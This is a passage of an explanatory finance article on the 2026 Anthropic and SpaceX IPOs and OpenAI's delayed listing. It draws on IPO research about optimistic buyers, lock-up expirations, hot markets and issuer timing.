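A company's prospects don't change sharply between 37 and 43 times sales, so narrowly missing the cutoff doesn't make Anthropic an ordinary large company. Ritter also told Charles Schwab that IPOs above 10 times sales have done worse on average than those at lower multiples, and Anthropic is far above 10.

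Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, slightly less than the average for all IPOs, while shares in the expensive group nearly doubled. The expensive group's later losses partly reversed that jump, and Anthropic's buyers have a smaller first-day gain to lose. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about*, still reported Ritter's estimate that the company gave up roughly $20 billion by selling below the first closing price, the most in any IPO. That total is the gain of $14.17 a share on all the shares sold, including those sold to the seven business partners.

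### The largest IPOs so far

No earlier IPO is close to these two in size. In September 2026 the financier Steve Rattner published a chart that valued SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI at $5.2 trillion together. The chart compared this with $4.1 trillion for all 3,365 American technology companies that listed between 1980 and 2025, valued at their first-day closing prices (Colliander, 2026, *Tre AI-bolag slår 45 år av börsnoteringar*). The older total isn't adjusted for inflation, which makes the three companies look larger by comparison, but even the largest technology companies to list in the past were much smaller.

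Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*, followed the six biggest technology IPOs since 2012: Facebook, Alibaba, Uber, Snowflake, Rivian and Arm. Six months after listing, only Arm was above its first close, and the other five trailed the S&P 500. Three lost more than half their value within a year. An investor who put $10,000 into each would have been about $10,000 behind the same investment in an index fund after six months.

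A Reuters analysis from May 2026 covers more companies. It found that three-quarters of the 50 highest-valued IPOs of the previous five years had trailed the S&P 500, according to Traders Union's *SpaceX IPO outlook highlights risk of underperforming the U.S. market*. The average return was 27%, against 53% for the index. Much of that 27% came from two chip companies, Astera Labs (up more than 700%) and Arm (up about 400%). If the average counts every company equally, the other 48 gained only about 5% on average. Many of the 50 probably listed in the boom year of 2021, so this evidence overlaps with the evidence on hot markets.

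Six months or five years can be too short to judge a company that goes on to dominate its industry. Phillips (2026) notes in *The Professor Who Tracks Every US IPO Just Issued a Warning* that even the eventual winners, including Facebook (now Meta), fell in their early years. Ritter gave Charles Schwab more extreme examples. Apple trailed the market for its first 22 years as a listed company. Google was worth $28 billion at the end of its first day in 2004, and its parent Alphabet is now worth more than $4 trillion.

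Anthropic has much less room for a gain like Google's. If it became as valuable as Alphabet is now, its market value would be about three times its value at the first close, whereas Google's has grown more than 140-fold. The few very large winners that raise the average return of past IPOs were mostly small when they listed, and a company that starts above a trillion dollars is unlikely to match their gains.

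### How much revenue Anthropic would need

We can learn little from the comparison groups about a company of this size, so it helps to work out what Anthropic would have to achieve. Suppose its shares return 10% a year, roughly the long-run average for American shares, for three years. With no dividends and no new shares, its market value would rise from $1.3 trillion to $1.3 trillion × 1.1³ = $1.73 trillion. If the shares then traded at 10 times sales, Anthropic would need revenue of about $173 billion over the preceding twelve months.

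The next table shows the result for three price-to-sales ratios. The growth rates start from either $35 billion, the revenue of the last twelve months, or $68 billion, which is four times third-quarter revenue.

| Price-to-sales ratio after three years | Revenue needed | Yearly growth from $35 billion | Yearly growth from $68 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | $346 billion | 115% | 72% |
| 10 | $173 billion | 70% | 37% |
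| 20 | $87 billion | 35% | 8% |

Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, after nearly tripling in the second. If it kept growing 45% a quarter, it would pass a yearly rate of $173 billion in the second quarter of 2027, but it almost certainly won't keep up that pace for three years.

A modest difference in how fast growth fades would separate a good investment from a bad one. If the quarterly growth rate halved every quarter, to 22.5%, then 11.25% and so on, revenue would level off at about $103 billion a year, which is enough at 20 times sales but well short at 10. If the rate fell by only one-fourth each quarter, revenue in the third year would be about $219 billion, which is enough at 10 times sales but not at 5. Both paths are only illustrations.

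The right price-to-sales ratio depends on profit margin, because it equals that margin multiplied by the price-to-earnings ratio, which is market value divided by yearly profit. If Anthropic kept 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, 5 times sales would be 20 times earnings, 10 times sales would be 40, and 20 times sales would be 80. A much higher margin would lower these earnings multiples. A ratio of 20 times sales is possible for a very large company, since Nvidia, whose chips earn very large profits, traded at 24 times sales in May, according to Daily Sabah. Anthropic's margin will depend heavily on what it pays for compute.

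The $173 billion is also somewhat low, because Anthropic's share count will grow. If the starting value is the $1.58 trillion that includes employees' options and stock units, the revenue needed at 10 times sales rises to about $210 billion. Future stock awards would raise it further.

The same calculation gives a much harder target for SpaceX. A market value of $2.1 trillion growing at 10% a year would reach $2.8 trillion in three years. At 10 times sales, SpaceX would then need revenue of $280 billion, about fifteen times what it had in 2025. Its revenue would have to more than double every year until the middle of 2029. At 20 times sales, it would still need $140 billion, more than seven times its 2025 revenue.

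## How optimistic buyers and scarce shares raise a price

In 1977 the economist Edward Miller explained how a share can trade well above what most investors think it is worth. If investors disagree about a company and cannot easily bet against it, the optimists set the price, because everyone else stays away. Miller was thinking particularly of new issues, since opinions about a young company differ widely and usually only a small part of its shares is for sale.

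### Miller's argument

Suppose 1,000 investors will each buy one share if it costs no more than they think it is worth, and their estimates are spread evenly from $40 to $160, with an average of $100. If 200 shares are on sale, the price is $136, because 200 investors think a share is worth at least that much. If 500 are on sale, the price is $100, even though the estimates are the same. Each extra share lowers the price by 12 cents, because the seller has to sell it to an investor with a lower estimate.

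The 800 people who think the share is worth less than $136 don't affect the price here unless they can sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later, ideally for less. If they borrowed and sold 300 shares, the optimists would have to hold 500 instead of 200, and the price would fall to $100. Miller's argument depends on short selling being difficult or expensive. It often is with a new issue, because a lock-up usually stops insiders from lending their shares as well as selling them.

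People who buy at $136 can lose money if more shares come onto the market or if opinions converge as the company reports its results. If the estimates narrowed to between $80 and $120, the average would still be $100, but with 200 shares for sale, the price would drop to $112 a share.

The argument also explains high first-day returns. *Short-Sales Constraints and Aftermarket IPO Pricing* (Patatoukas, Sloan and Wang, 2019) quotes Miller's view that "the small minority who think highly enough" of a new issue to buy it determine its price. A bank that bases the offer price on a typical investor's estimate will set the price below what those buyers would pay.

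Miller's buyers are a little naive. Someone who gets a share at $136 could notice that 800 of the 1,000 investors didn't want it at that price, and lower their own estimate. If everybody did this, the overpricing would disappear. But buyers may also pay more than their own estimate if they expect to earn fees by lending their shares to short sellers. Patatoukas and colleagues cite a 2002 model by Duffie, Gârleanu and Pedersen in which these expected fees can push the price above even the most optimistic estimate.

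The evidence on listed companies in general is mixed. *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* finds that shares with more disagreement among analysts later earned higher returns, the opposite of what Miller's argument implies. New issues are a better place to look for the effect, because few of their shares trade at first.

### Selling to the optimists gradually

Miller took the number of shares as given. *Hot Markets, Investor Sentiment, and IPO Pricing* (Ljungqvist, Nanda and Singh, 2006) models what a company and its banks would do if they knew that some buyers were too optimistic. In the model, regular investors, mostly institutions that deal with the banks repeatedly, value the company correctly. Sentiment investors overvalue it and arrive over time while the hot market lasts.

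In the paper's first draft, Ljungqvist, Nanda and Singh (2001) wrote the price that sentiment investors will pay as

V = V_R + a − λQ

V_R is the long-run value that regular investors expect, a is the extra amount that the most optimistic buyer would pay, and Q is the number of shares the optimists hold. λ measures how fast the price must fall for them to hold more.

Suppose V_R = $50, a = $40 and λ = $0.20 per million shares, and the company sells 80 million shares. On the first day, there are only enough optimists to hold 40 million. If the hot market continues, the rest arrive later, and optimists hold all the shares at a price of 50 + 40 − 16 = $74. But there is an even chance that the hot market ends before they arrive and the price drops to $50.

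If all 80 million shares went on the market at once, regular investors would have to keep half of them. They would pay only $62 a share, the average of $74 and $50, so the company could raise at most $4.96 billion. The company raises more by selling the whole issue to regular investors, who resell 40 million shares at $74 on the first day and hold back the rest. The shares they hold back are worth $62 each to them on average, so they break even at an offer price of $68, which brings the company $5.44 billion.

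The share then rises 9% on its first day, from $68 to $74, and eventually falls 32% to $50. The offer price is therefore too low compared with the first-day price but too high compared with the long-run price. If there were enough optimists on the first day to buy every share, there would be no first-day gain, but later buyers would still lose money. A modest first-day return is therefore weak evidence that a price is sensible.

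Each regular investor would rather sell everything at $74 straight away, but if they all did, they would flood the market. Banks can discourage this by threatening to leave quick sellers out of future IPOs. The threat is weaker near the end of a hot market, when few good IPOs are left to miss. Regular investors then hold back fewer shares, the company sells a smaller issue at a higher price, and later losses are larger. Ljungqvist and colleagues also predicted that insiders would get out of their lock-ups early if demand from optimists turned out stronger than expected.

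### Signs of over-optimistic buyers

In some European markets, researchers can see what small investors thought before or during an IPO. François Derrien's *IPO Pricing in "Hot" Market Conditions* (2005) measures how much individuals ordered in French offerings that reserved some shares for them. Offerings with heavy orders from individuals tended to have high offer prices, large first-day returns and poor long-run returns.

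Cornelli, Goldreich and Ljungqvist (2006), in *Investor sentiment and pre-IPO markets*, studied Europe's "grey market", where small investors trade shares before an IPO. High grey-market prices predicted the first-day closing price very well, but low ones did not. Share prices fell back in the long run only after high grey-market prices. Miller's argument implies this pattern, because institutions sell to small investors who are too optimistic, so the price follows those investors' opinions, but keep their shares when small investors are too gloomy, so the gloom has little effect.

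In *Are IPOs Really Underpriced?* (2004), Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Bhaskaran Swaminathan compared the offer prices of more than 2,000 American IPOs from 1980 to 1997 with the prices of similar listed companies, relative to measures such as sales and earnings. The median offer price was 14% to 50% too high by this comparison, depending on how they chose the similar companies. The most overpriced IPOs rose most on the first day and did worst afterward. These results match the model, in which a $50 share is offered at $68, although some of the companies may have deserved a higher price because investors had good reason to expect faster growth.

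IPOs with little free float rise more on their first day. According to Currency News, shares of companies that floated 10% or less of their stock rose 32.4% on average, compared with 7.6% for those that floated more than 40%. But investors may also be more excited about the companies that float little, so the small float may not be the only cause.

Patatoukas and colleagues dealt with this by sorting IPOs on both likely disagreement and the fraction of shares sold. They scored likely disagreement using each company's sales growth, operating losses and spending on intangibles such as research, all taken from the prospectus. IPOs with a low score and a large fraction sold rose 5.5% on the first day, on average, and hardly moved when their lock-ups ended. Those with a high score and a small fraction sold rose 44.4%, then lost 10.1% in the four weeks around the end of the lock-up.

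Shares in the high-disagreement group were also harder to sell short. Around the end of the lock-up, the annual fee for borrowing a share averaged 15.1% in that group and 0.8% in the low-disagreement group. Short sellers had already borrowed 76% of the high-disagreement shares available to lend. Twitter, which sold 13% of its shares when it went public in 2013, was in the high-disagreement group. Its shares rose 73% on the first day and fell 18% when the lock-up ended six months later.

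A fee of 15% a year is only about 1.2% over four weeks, far less than the 10% that a short seller would have gained on average, so the fee alone cannot have kept pessimists away. Patatoukas and colleagues point to other obstacles, including the difficulty of finding shares to borrow, the risk that the lender recalls them, and the volatility of a single young stock. Earlier, Edwards and Hanley doubted that short selling was so hard. They found plenty of it in the first days of trading in 388 IPOs from 2005 and 2006, though they conceded that some would-be short sellers may have been unable to borrow shares.

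### What happens when lock-ups end

The end of a lock-up is a good test of Miller's argument because everybody knows the date in advance. Investors learn nothing about the business when it arrives, so the price should not move unless the number of tradable shares matters. Field and Hanka studied 1,948 lock-up expirations from 1988 to 1997 and found an average three-day return of −1.5%, with larger falls for venture-backed companies, according to *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares* (Schultz, 2006).

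Internet companies fell further. Ofek and Richardson (2003), in *DotCom Mania*, followed 305 that went public between January 1998 and April 2000. Compared with an index of internet stocks, they lost 4.1% in the five days up to the end of the lock-up and another 3.3% in the ten days after it. Up to February 2000, the shares did about 26 percentage points worse against the index in the six months after this period than in the six months before it. Insiders sold gradually. The average company had fewer than one insider sale in the month before the lock-up ended and about four a month afterward.

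Ofek and Richardson also found that internet stocks were unusually hard to sell short. In February 2000, 46% of them were among the 10% of all stocks that cost the most to borrow. Option prices were another sign that shorting was difficult. An investor can copy the return on a share by buying a call option (a right to buy the share at a fixed price), selling a put option (a right to sell it at that price) and lending some cash. If the share costs more than this copy, traders can normally profit by shorting the share and buying the copy, which closes the gap. The share was too expensive relative to the copy for 36% of the option pairs on internet stocks, compared with 24% for other companies.

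Ofek and Richardson argued that the wave of lock-up expirations in early 2000 helped end the internet boom. Schultz tested this on the five weeks from March 13 to April 17, 2000, when an equally weighted group of internet stocks lost 58%. If extra shares caused the crash, stocks still locked up should have fallen least, but they fell most, losing 61%, while those whose lock-ups had ended more than three months earlier lost 54%. Internet stocks also did not have significantly lower returns in months with more expirations. In his regressions, the overall fall in the market accounted for about 42 of the 58 percentage points and lock-up expirations for at most 13.

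Schultz did find that a stock lost about 7% relative to the market in the six days ending on its own lockup expiration date. The two papers therefore agree that releasing extra shares lowers a company's share price, but they disagree about whether the releases can bring down a whole sector. Schultz has the better evidence on that question. Prices in 2000 seem to have fallen mainly because optimists changed their minds, not because insiders gave them too many shares to buy.

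### Who could buy SpaceX and Anthropic, and how much

Anthropic and SpaceX both look like the kind of company investors tend to disagree about. Anthropic is growing fast, losing money and spending heavily on research, and SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025, according to Carson Group. Both also sold a small fraction of their shares. SpaceX sold roughly 556 million shares at $135 each, a little over 4% of the company. Anthropic's free float started at 8.4%, but MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that directors, officers and current and former staff could sell up to 315 million more shares from the first day, raising it to 10.8%.

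Still, shares aren't necessarily scarce because only a small percentage of them is for sale. In Miller's argument, the price depends on the number of shares available relative to the money optimists have, not on the total number of shares in the company. Anthropic's 1,127 million available shares were worth about $110 billion at the first close. In Ofek and Richardson's sample, the average internet company had a total market value of $3.8 billion, and most of its shares were not for sale. Holding up Anthropic's price therefore takes far more optimists, or far richer ones. The small percentage does show how many more shares could come onto the market later.

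Individual investors had better access to these offerings than to most. Their portion was up to 20% at Anthropic and, according to reports before the sale, about 30% at SpaceX. SpaceX also made separate offers to individuals in Europe, and its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) covers up to 55.6 million shares for buyers in the European Union, equal to a tenth of the main offering. In Derrien's and Cornelli and colleagues' data, strong demand from individual investors was a warning sign. But not every individual buyer is necessarily too optimistic, and institutions must still have bought most of the shares in both offerings.

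SpaceX also reserved up to 5% of the offering, with no lock-up, for certain employees and for friends and family of its executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Reserves Up to 5% of IPO Stock for Staff and Friends* (2026). These buyers could sell immediately for a quick profit, which made shares slightly less scarce.

Index funds are another group of buyers who ignore the price, because they have to buy whatever joins the index they track. Currency News reports that index providers, including Nasdaq, came under pressure to admit SpaceX early, and funds that track Nasdaq's indexes will probably buy Anthropic too. Such purchases usually have a modest effect on the price. In the studies Schultz reviewed, shares gained around 3% when they joined the S&P 500. Index funds also lend out many of their shares, which makes short selling easier.

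The cost of borrowing the shares after the offering is the condition that matters most and the hardest to judge, because the terms of the offering do not determine it and lending fees can change quickly. Shares of very large companies are usually cheap to borrow because institutions own a lot of them and earn money by lending them. Exchanges can also list options on a heavily traded new share within days, and a pessimist can then buy a put option instead of borrowing. Options help less when shares are scarce, though, because the dealer who sells the put usually shorts the share as protection and adds the cost of borrowing to the option's price.

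If pessimists couldn't short a share, the fee for borrowing it would probably be 10% a year or more, and the share would cost more than an equivalent position built from options, as many internet stocks did in 2000. First-day returns are a rougher clue. SpaceX and Anthropic each rose less than 20% from the offer price to the first close, while the IPOs that Patatoukas and colleagues thought most prone to overpricing rose 44%. In the model of Ljungqvist and colleagues, a small rise could also mean that optimists bought most of the shares straight away. But the problem is probably milder for SpaceX and Anthropic than it was for Twitter, because their shares should be much easier to borrow.

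### More shares to come

Neither company used a single lock-up date. SpaceX's filing set out a staged schedule (Quartz, 2026). Insiders could sell up to 20% of their eligible shares after the first quarterly results, and another 10% if the price had risen at least 30% above the offer price. They could sell a further 7% on each of five dates between 70 and 135 days after the offering, then 28% after the third-quarter results and the rest at 180 days. The extra 10% resembles the early release that Ljungqvist and colleagues predicted for issues with unexpectedly strong demand, except that SpaceX set the terms in advance.

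The first release, on August 6, covered more than 900 million shares (Towfighi, 2026, *More than 900 million SpaceX shares unlock today. Here’s what to know*). That was over one and a half times as many as SpaceX sold in the IPO. If those shares were the 20% portion of the schedule, the whole schedule covers about 4.5 billion shares, and nearly 40% of the company would be tradable after the final release. That release is on December 8 (Carter, 2026, *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date*).

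Elon Musk, the chief executive, holds about 6.4 billion shares and can't sell any for 366 days, according to Fortune (2026). He can sell them all from June 2027, but he has a strong reason to keep most of them because they give him control of the company.

Anthropic took a somewhat different approach. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported in August that the company was considering letting existing shareholders sell in the IPO itself, with longer lock-ups than usual. Those shareholders ended up selling only 2% of the offering. MarketWatch lists the dates when others may sell.

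| Date | Newly tradable shares (up to) | Total tradable | Fraction of shares in issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IPO | 1,127 million | 1,127 million | 8.4% |
| First trading day, staff and directors | 315 million | 1,442 million | 10.8% |
| December 15, 2026 | 303 million | 1,745 million | 13.0% |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million | 2,048 million | 15.3% |
| January 19 | 353 million | 2,401 million | 17.9% |
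| February 2 | 353 million | 2,754 million | 20.6% |
| Two trading days after the 2026 results | 1,700 million | 4,454 million | 33.2% |

More locked-up shares are released after each set of quarterly results, so the 180-day rule of thumb, which would have freed them all in mid-May, is a poor guide to Anthropic.

Miller's argument implies that, other things being equal, the price should fall when these shares are released, but only to the extent that holders sell them. In the example with 1,000 investors, the price falls from $136 to $100 if insiders sell all 300 released shares, but only to $124 if they sell 100. Employees with most of their wealth in one company have good reason to sell some of their shares whatever they think of the price. Investors such as Amazon and Google may prefer to hold theirs.

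The market as a whole also has to absorb the shares. Carson Group reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that lock-up expirations would free about $500 billion of shares for sale in 2026, and more in 2027. Schultz counted just over $200 billion of internet company shares freed in the four months to March 2000, which would be considerably more in today's money. His results are a reason not to assume that expirations on this scale cause a crash.

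Spreading out the releases should turn one sharp fall into several small ones. A lawyer quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2026) thought SpaceX's approach was probably better for the market than "one big lock-up cliff". Staggered releases also make the theory harder to test. Typical stocks lost 1.5% to 2% around the end of a single lock-up, and each of Anthropic's releases frees only part of the locked shares. A share that commonly moves 4% in a day will move about 7% over three days for unrelated reasons (4 × √3), so a small fall or rise on December 15 would be almost impossible to tell from chance. A better test is how Anthropic performs against other AI shares while its tradable stock grows from a twelfth of the company to a third.

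## Whether companies sell shares when prices are high

Optimistic buyers can overpay for new shares only if a company decides to sell to them, and most companies have some choice about when to sell. Suppose a share is really worth V and the company sells new ones at a higher price P. If the new shares make up a fraction f of all shares after the sale, every share is then worth

(1 − f)V + fP

When a company sells new shares, each old share gains f(P − V), where f is the new shares' fraction of the total, P is the offer price, and V is what a share was worth before the sale. The new buyers pay for this gain. The new shares in Anthropic's IPO were about 8% of the total. If a share was worth only half of the $83 offer price, the sale made the earlier owners about 8% richer, or $3.40 a share. Owners who sold their own shares at $83 would have gained far more, because they would have received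 twice what the shares were worth.

### Hot and cold markets

IPOs come in waves. *IPO boom times are back* (Roberts, 2026) reports that 476 companies went public in the United States in 1999, 311 in 2021 and only 38 in 2022. Economists call the busy periods hot markets. Some identify them by counting offerings, while Roger Ibbotson and Jeffrey Jaffe, in a 1975 article, looked for periods when new shares rose unusually fast in their first month.

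Periods of high early returns on new shares tend to last for a while. Lowry and Schwert, in *IPO Market Cycles*, found that more companies file for an IPO after such periods and fewer withdraw, even though a large early gain means that companies are selling their shares too cheaply. One likely reason is that when one new share jumps, the next company learns that investors will pay more than its bankers thought.

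Baker and Wurgler (2000), in *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns*, asked whether companies as a group sell shares at good times. For each year from 1927 to 1996, they divided the value of new shares by the value of new shares and bonds together. This "equity share" averaged 21%. The American stock market lost an average of 6% in the year after the equity share was above 27%, and gained an average of 14% in the year after it was below 14%.

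Companies that issue more shares and fewer bonds are safer, so their shares should return a little less, but Baker and Wurgler calculated that this explains less than a twentieth of the pattern. They also found that total business investment hardly predicted the next year's returns, so the pattern does not seem to come from companies selling shares whenever they have more to invest in. They concluded that managers time the market. However, companies issue relatively more shares after the market has risen, so Schultz's pseudo market timing could produce some of the pattern.

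Lowry (2003), in *Why does IPO volume fluctuate so much?*, found that private companies' demand for capital and investors' optimism both had large effects on the number of IPOs. Buyers' fear that better-informed owners were selling them bad shares had a small effect.

Helwege and Liang (2004), in *Initial Public Offerings in Hot and Cold Markets*, found that companies that listed in hot markets between 1975 and 2000 were mostly similar to those that listed in quiet times. IPOs came from the same few industries in both, and different industries usually had their busy periods at the same time. If hot markets came from new technologies that suddenly needed funding, the two groups of companies should have differed more.

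Internet companies are a good example. The market for IPOs nearly closed in late 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management failed. Only twelve companies went public from September to November, but half of them were in the industry category that included eBay. The market was hot again by mid-1999. The internet had the same promise throughout, but investors' willingness to buy changed.

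Helwege and Liang also followed the companies for up to five years. Those that listed in hot markets had similar profits and growth to the others. They had raised more money in their IPOs but spent less on buildings and equipment. A 1997 version of the study compared companies that listed in 1983, a hot year, with companies that listed in 1988, a cold one. The businesses did about equally well, but the 1983 shares had worse returns, which suggests that their buyers had paid too much.

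The published study attributes hot markets mainly to optimistic investors and does not give managers' opportunism a large role. A company can therefore sell shares at too high a price without realizing it. This would still hurt buyers, but the company would not have deliberately timed the sale.

### When an industry's shares double

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested whether share sales help to predict crashes. They were responding to Fama, who defines a bubble as an irrational price rise that implies a predictable fall, and doubts that anyone can identify one in advance. They found 40 cases between 1928 and 2012 in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of these cases the shares then crashed, defined as a fall of at least 40% from some point within the next two years.

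The crashes included utilities in 1929 and computer software in 1999. In the 19 other cases, the shares gained another 46% on average over two years. One of those cases was also software, which gained 128% after August 1978.

Across all 40 cases, the average return over the next two years was zero, the same as the market's. Fama was therefore right that a sharp rise does not predict unusually poor returns on average, but it does predict a greater risk of a crash. An industry has about a 14% chance of crashing in a typical two-year period, but 53% of those that had beaten the market by 100 percentage points crashed, as did 80% of those that had beaten it by 150. The industries that crashed first rose by another 30% on average, so for about six months an investor who had sold as soon as the shares doubled would have seemed to have sold too early.

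Share sales helped distinguish the industries that crashed from those that didn't. Greenwood and colleagues counted the companies in each industry that had gone public or increased their number of shares by at least 5% in the past year. On average, these issuers made up 34% of the industry before a crash and 22% in the other cases. Revenue growth and trading volume were about as high in both groups. When the proportion of issuers was 10 percentage points higher, the industry's return over the next two years tended to be 10.6 points lower, or 5.9 points lower relative to the market.

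The evidence is fairly thin. Eight of the 21 crashes came from the two booms that ended in 1929 and 2000. Greenwood and colleagues also tested eleven possible warning signs, and with that many, some will look useful by luck. Issuance remained statistically significant after a lenient correction for this, but not after a strict one. They then looked at 107 similar price rises in other countries, 53 of which ended in crashes. Issuers made up 58% of companies before the crashes and 43% otherwise, but the difference was not statistically significant.

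The measure also fits 2026 poorly because it counts companies instead of dollars. In March 1999, about 265 of 551 software companies (48%) had recently issued shares. SpaceX and Anthropic would each count as one issuer, the same as the smallest software company. Alphabet's $30 billion share sale would not count, because it is less than 1% of Alphabet's value. No good precedent exists for judging whether a few enormous sales are as bad a sign as hundreds of small ones.

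### Price, cash or a rival

A company might sell shares because the price is high, because it needs money, or because a rival is about to list. Investors can use a rival's listing to value the industry, but the rival may also take money they had set aside for such companies. Any of these motives can produce a wave of IPOs, so an observer can't tell from the wave alone why companies are selling.

| Evidence | High price | Need for cash | Rival about to list |
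| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sells | Existing owners sell many shares | The company sells almost all of them | The company sells almost all of them |
| Money raised | Much of it stays in the bank | The company soon spends it | Either |
| Shares or bonds | Shares, even if borrowing is cheap | Whatever investors will buy | Shares |
| Date | After a rise, with delays after a fall | Before cash runs low, even in a weak market | Close to the rival's date |

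Sales by existing owners are probably the best evidence. As the example at the start of this section showed, owners who keep their shares gain only a little when the company sells new ones at too high a price. Those who think the price is far too high therefore have a strong reason to sell their own. Directors and senior officers of American companies usually have to report their trades within two business days. But employees also sell to spread their risk or pay taxes, and a lock-up can delay sales for months.

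How a company uses the money from its IPO may not be clear for years. Its later accounts are more useful than its prospectus, which usually describes planned spending in general terms. The companies that went public in hot markets and raised more but invested less in buildings and equipment look more like sellers taking advantage of a high price than companies short of cash.

Poor returns after a share sale do not show that the company sold because its shares were expensive. Huang and Ritter (2018), in *The Puzzle of Frequent and Large Issues of Debt and Equity*, studied companies that had raised money repeatedly in the past three years. Over the next year, companies with three debt issues trailed those that had issued nothing by 0.62% a month, and companies with three share issues trailed them by 1.25% a month. The shortfall after repeated borrowing was therefore about half the shortfall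 after repeated share sales, and overpriced shares are unlikely to explain that half. Companies that raise a lot of money in any form may spend it badly.

### The offerings of 2026

SpaceX and Anthropic raised about $168 billion between them in their 2026 IPOs, more than six times the average annual total for American IPOs from 1980 to 2025, without adjusting for inflation. That average, about $26 billion, comes from Roberts's total of $1.19 trillion for the period, which seems to be the money raised in all the IPOs that Ritter counts.

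2026 was less clearly a hot market in the sense the research uses. Roberts wrote in January that the number of IPOs would almost certainly not match that of 1999. SpaceX and Anthropic shares each rose less than 20% on their first day, close to the average since 1980 and far below the 65% average of 1999 and 2000. Record share sales also do not always mean a high equity share. New share issues in 1993 were among the highest up to that time, but companies sold so many bonds that the equity share stayed low.

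SpaceX was founded in 2002 and could have gone public in many earlier years. It chose to do so when investors would value it at about 96 times its 2025 revenue. It raised $75 billion, which was four times that revenue and about fifteen times its 2025 loss. This is consistent with issuer timing.

The merger with xAI in February makes it more plausible that SpaceX needs cash, because SpaceX took on a developer that has to buy large amounts of compute. The merger is weak evidence that SpaceX was taking advantage of a high share price. Greenwood and Hanson cite research showing that companies that pay for acquisitions with their own shares tend to have poor returns later, perhaps because they do it when their shares are expensive. But Elon Musk ran both SpaceX and xAI, and investors valued both mainly on expected growth, so if SpaceX's shares were expensive, the xAI shares it received probably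 were too.

Musk cannot sell his shares until June 2027, so they don't help in judging the motive. Other insiders could sell some of theirs from August. If they sold most of what they were allowed to, the case for timing would be stronger, although early employees who had waited many years to sell would have other reasons too. For now, the evidence for issuer timing at SpaceX is moderate and rests mostly on the price.

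Anthropic proposed its price range during a sell-off in AI shares. A company that only wanted to sell at the top of the market would have waited. Anthropic could have delayed, because when it filed its draft in June, it said that the offering would depend on "market conditions and other factors". By November, though, it had published its full filing, and a late withdrawal might have worried customers and suppliers.

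The offer price was still high compared with what private investors had paid in May. Counting employees' options and stock units, it valued Anthropic at about $1.34 trillion, 39% more. Anthropic could sell at a higher price even though AI shares had fallen because its business had grown so fast.

The company didn't urgently need the money, since it still held nearly all the cash it had raised earlier. But it had promised to spend several times that amount on compute. A company in that position has good reason to raise money long before the bills arrive, even at a price it considers fair, because investors may be less willing later.

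Only about 2% of the shares sold in the IPO came from existing shareholders, which also counts against the idea that companies time their offerings to high prices. But staff and directors were free to sell shares equal to another 28% of the offering from the first day of trading, and the number they sold would be better evidence than the offering itself. So far, Anthropic's listing is only weak evidence of such timing.

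Rivalry with OpenAI may have influenced the date, since listing in November let Anthropic avoid competing for the same investors' money. But it can't have been the only reason, because OpenAI was already leaning toward 2027 and Anthropic could have waited several months and still listed first.

Alphabet's share sale may be better evidence of timing than either IPO. Young developers have trouble borrowing, so their choice of shares over bonds is weak evidence of what they think of the price. Alphabet has large profits and could borrow cheaply, but it planned to raise up to $70 billion from shares and convertible securities. It may have wanted to keep its debt low while spending heavily on data centers. Even so, managers who thought their shares were cheap would have had good reason to borrow more instead.

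### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had confidentially submitted a draft IPO filing, a week after Anthropic. It had not chosen a date to go public, and said there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company". It also said the filing gave it the option to go public sooner. The timing looks like a response to Anthropic, but the filing did not commit OpenAI to going public.

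By late June, OpenAI was reportedly considering delaying its IPO until 2027. *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing a New York Times report, gave volatile technology shares as a reason. Any company has reason to avoid a volatile market, because the price can move a lot between the first investor meeting and the sale. But OpenAI's advisers had warned specifically that volatility could make individual investors less enthusiastic about the offering, and in the European studies those investors were the most likely to overpay.

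The second reported reason was the price. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, about 17% above March's $852 billion. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that he had rejected an earlier listing at a lower price. This is good evidence that OpenAI cared about the price, but it does not show that it thought $1 trillion was too much. If Altman believed the company was worth at least that, he was refusing to sell shares too cheaply. Timing of this kind would also produce waves of IPOs, because companies would hold back in bad markets, but it would not by itself make later buyers lose money.

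Safety work is a possible third reason. A developer might want to finish testing a model, or delay its release, without having to explain the lost revenue to public shareholders every quarter. That would fit OpenAI's remark about things that are easier as a private company, but OpenAI did not mention safety there, so this reason is much less certain than the other two. It would also be unrelated to issuer timing.

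The delay makes an urgent need for cash unlikely, at least in June, and OpenAI had raised $122 billion privately only a few months earlier. Rivalry does not seem to have decided the timing either, since waiting meant that Anthropic would probably list first. Some of OpenAI's investors would have preferred an earlier date. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell as much as 13% after reports of the delay.

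EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. OpenAI is also still trying to complete a private round, after cutting both the amount and the target valuation because of weak demand, so its need for cash may be more pressing than it was in June. Listing while AI shares are still depressed would suggest that it needs the money. If it postpones again until they recover, the more likely reason will be that it wants a higher price.

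## How uncertainty about growth can justify a high price

Explanations based on investor sentiment and issuer timing assume that shares sometimes cost more than they are worth. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, finance professors at the University of Chicago, have argued since the early 2000s that very high prices for young companies can be reasonable. In their view, uncertainty about a company's growth rate raises its value, because growing faster than expected adds more to its eventual size than growing slower by the same amount takes away.

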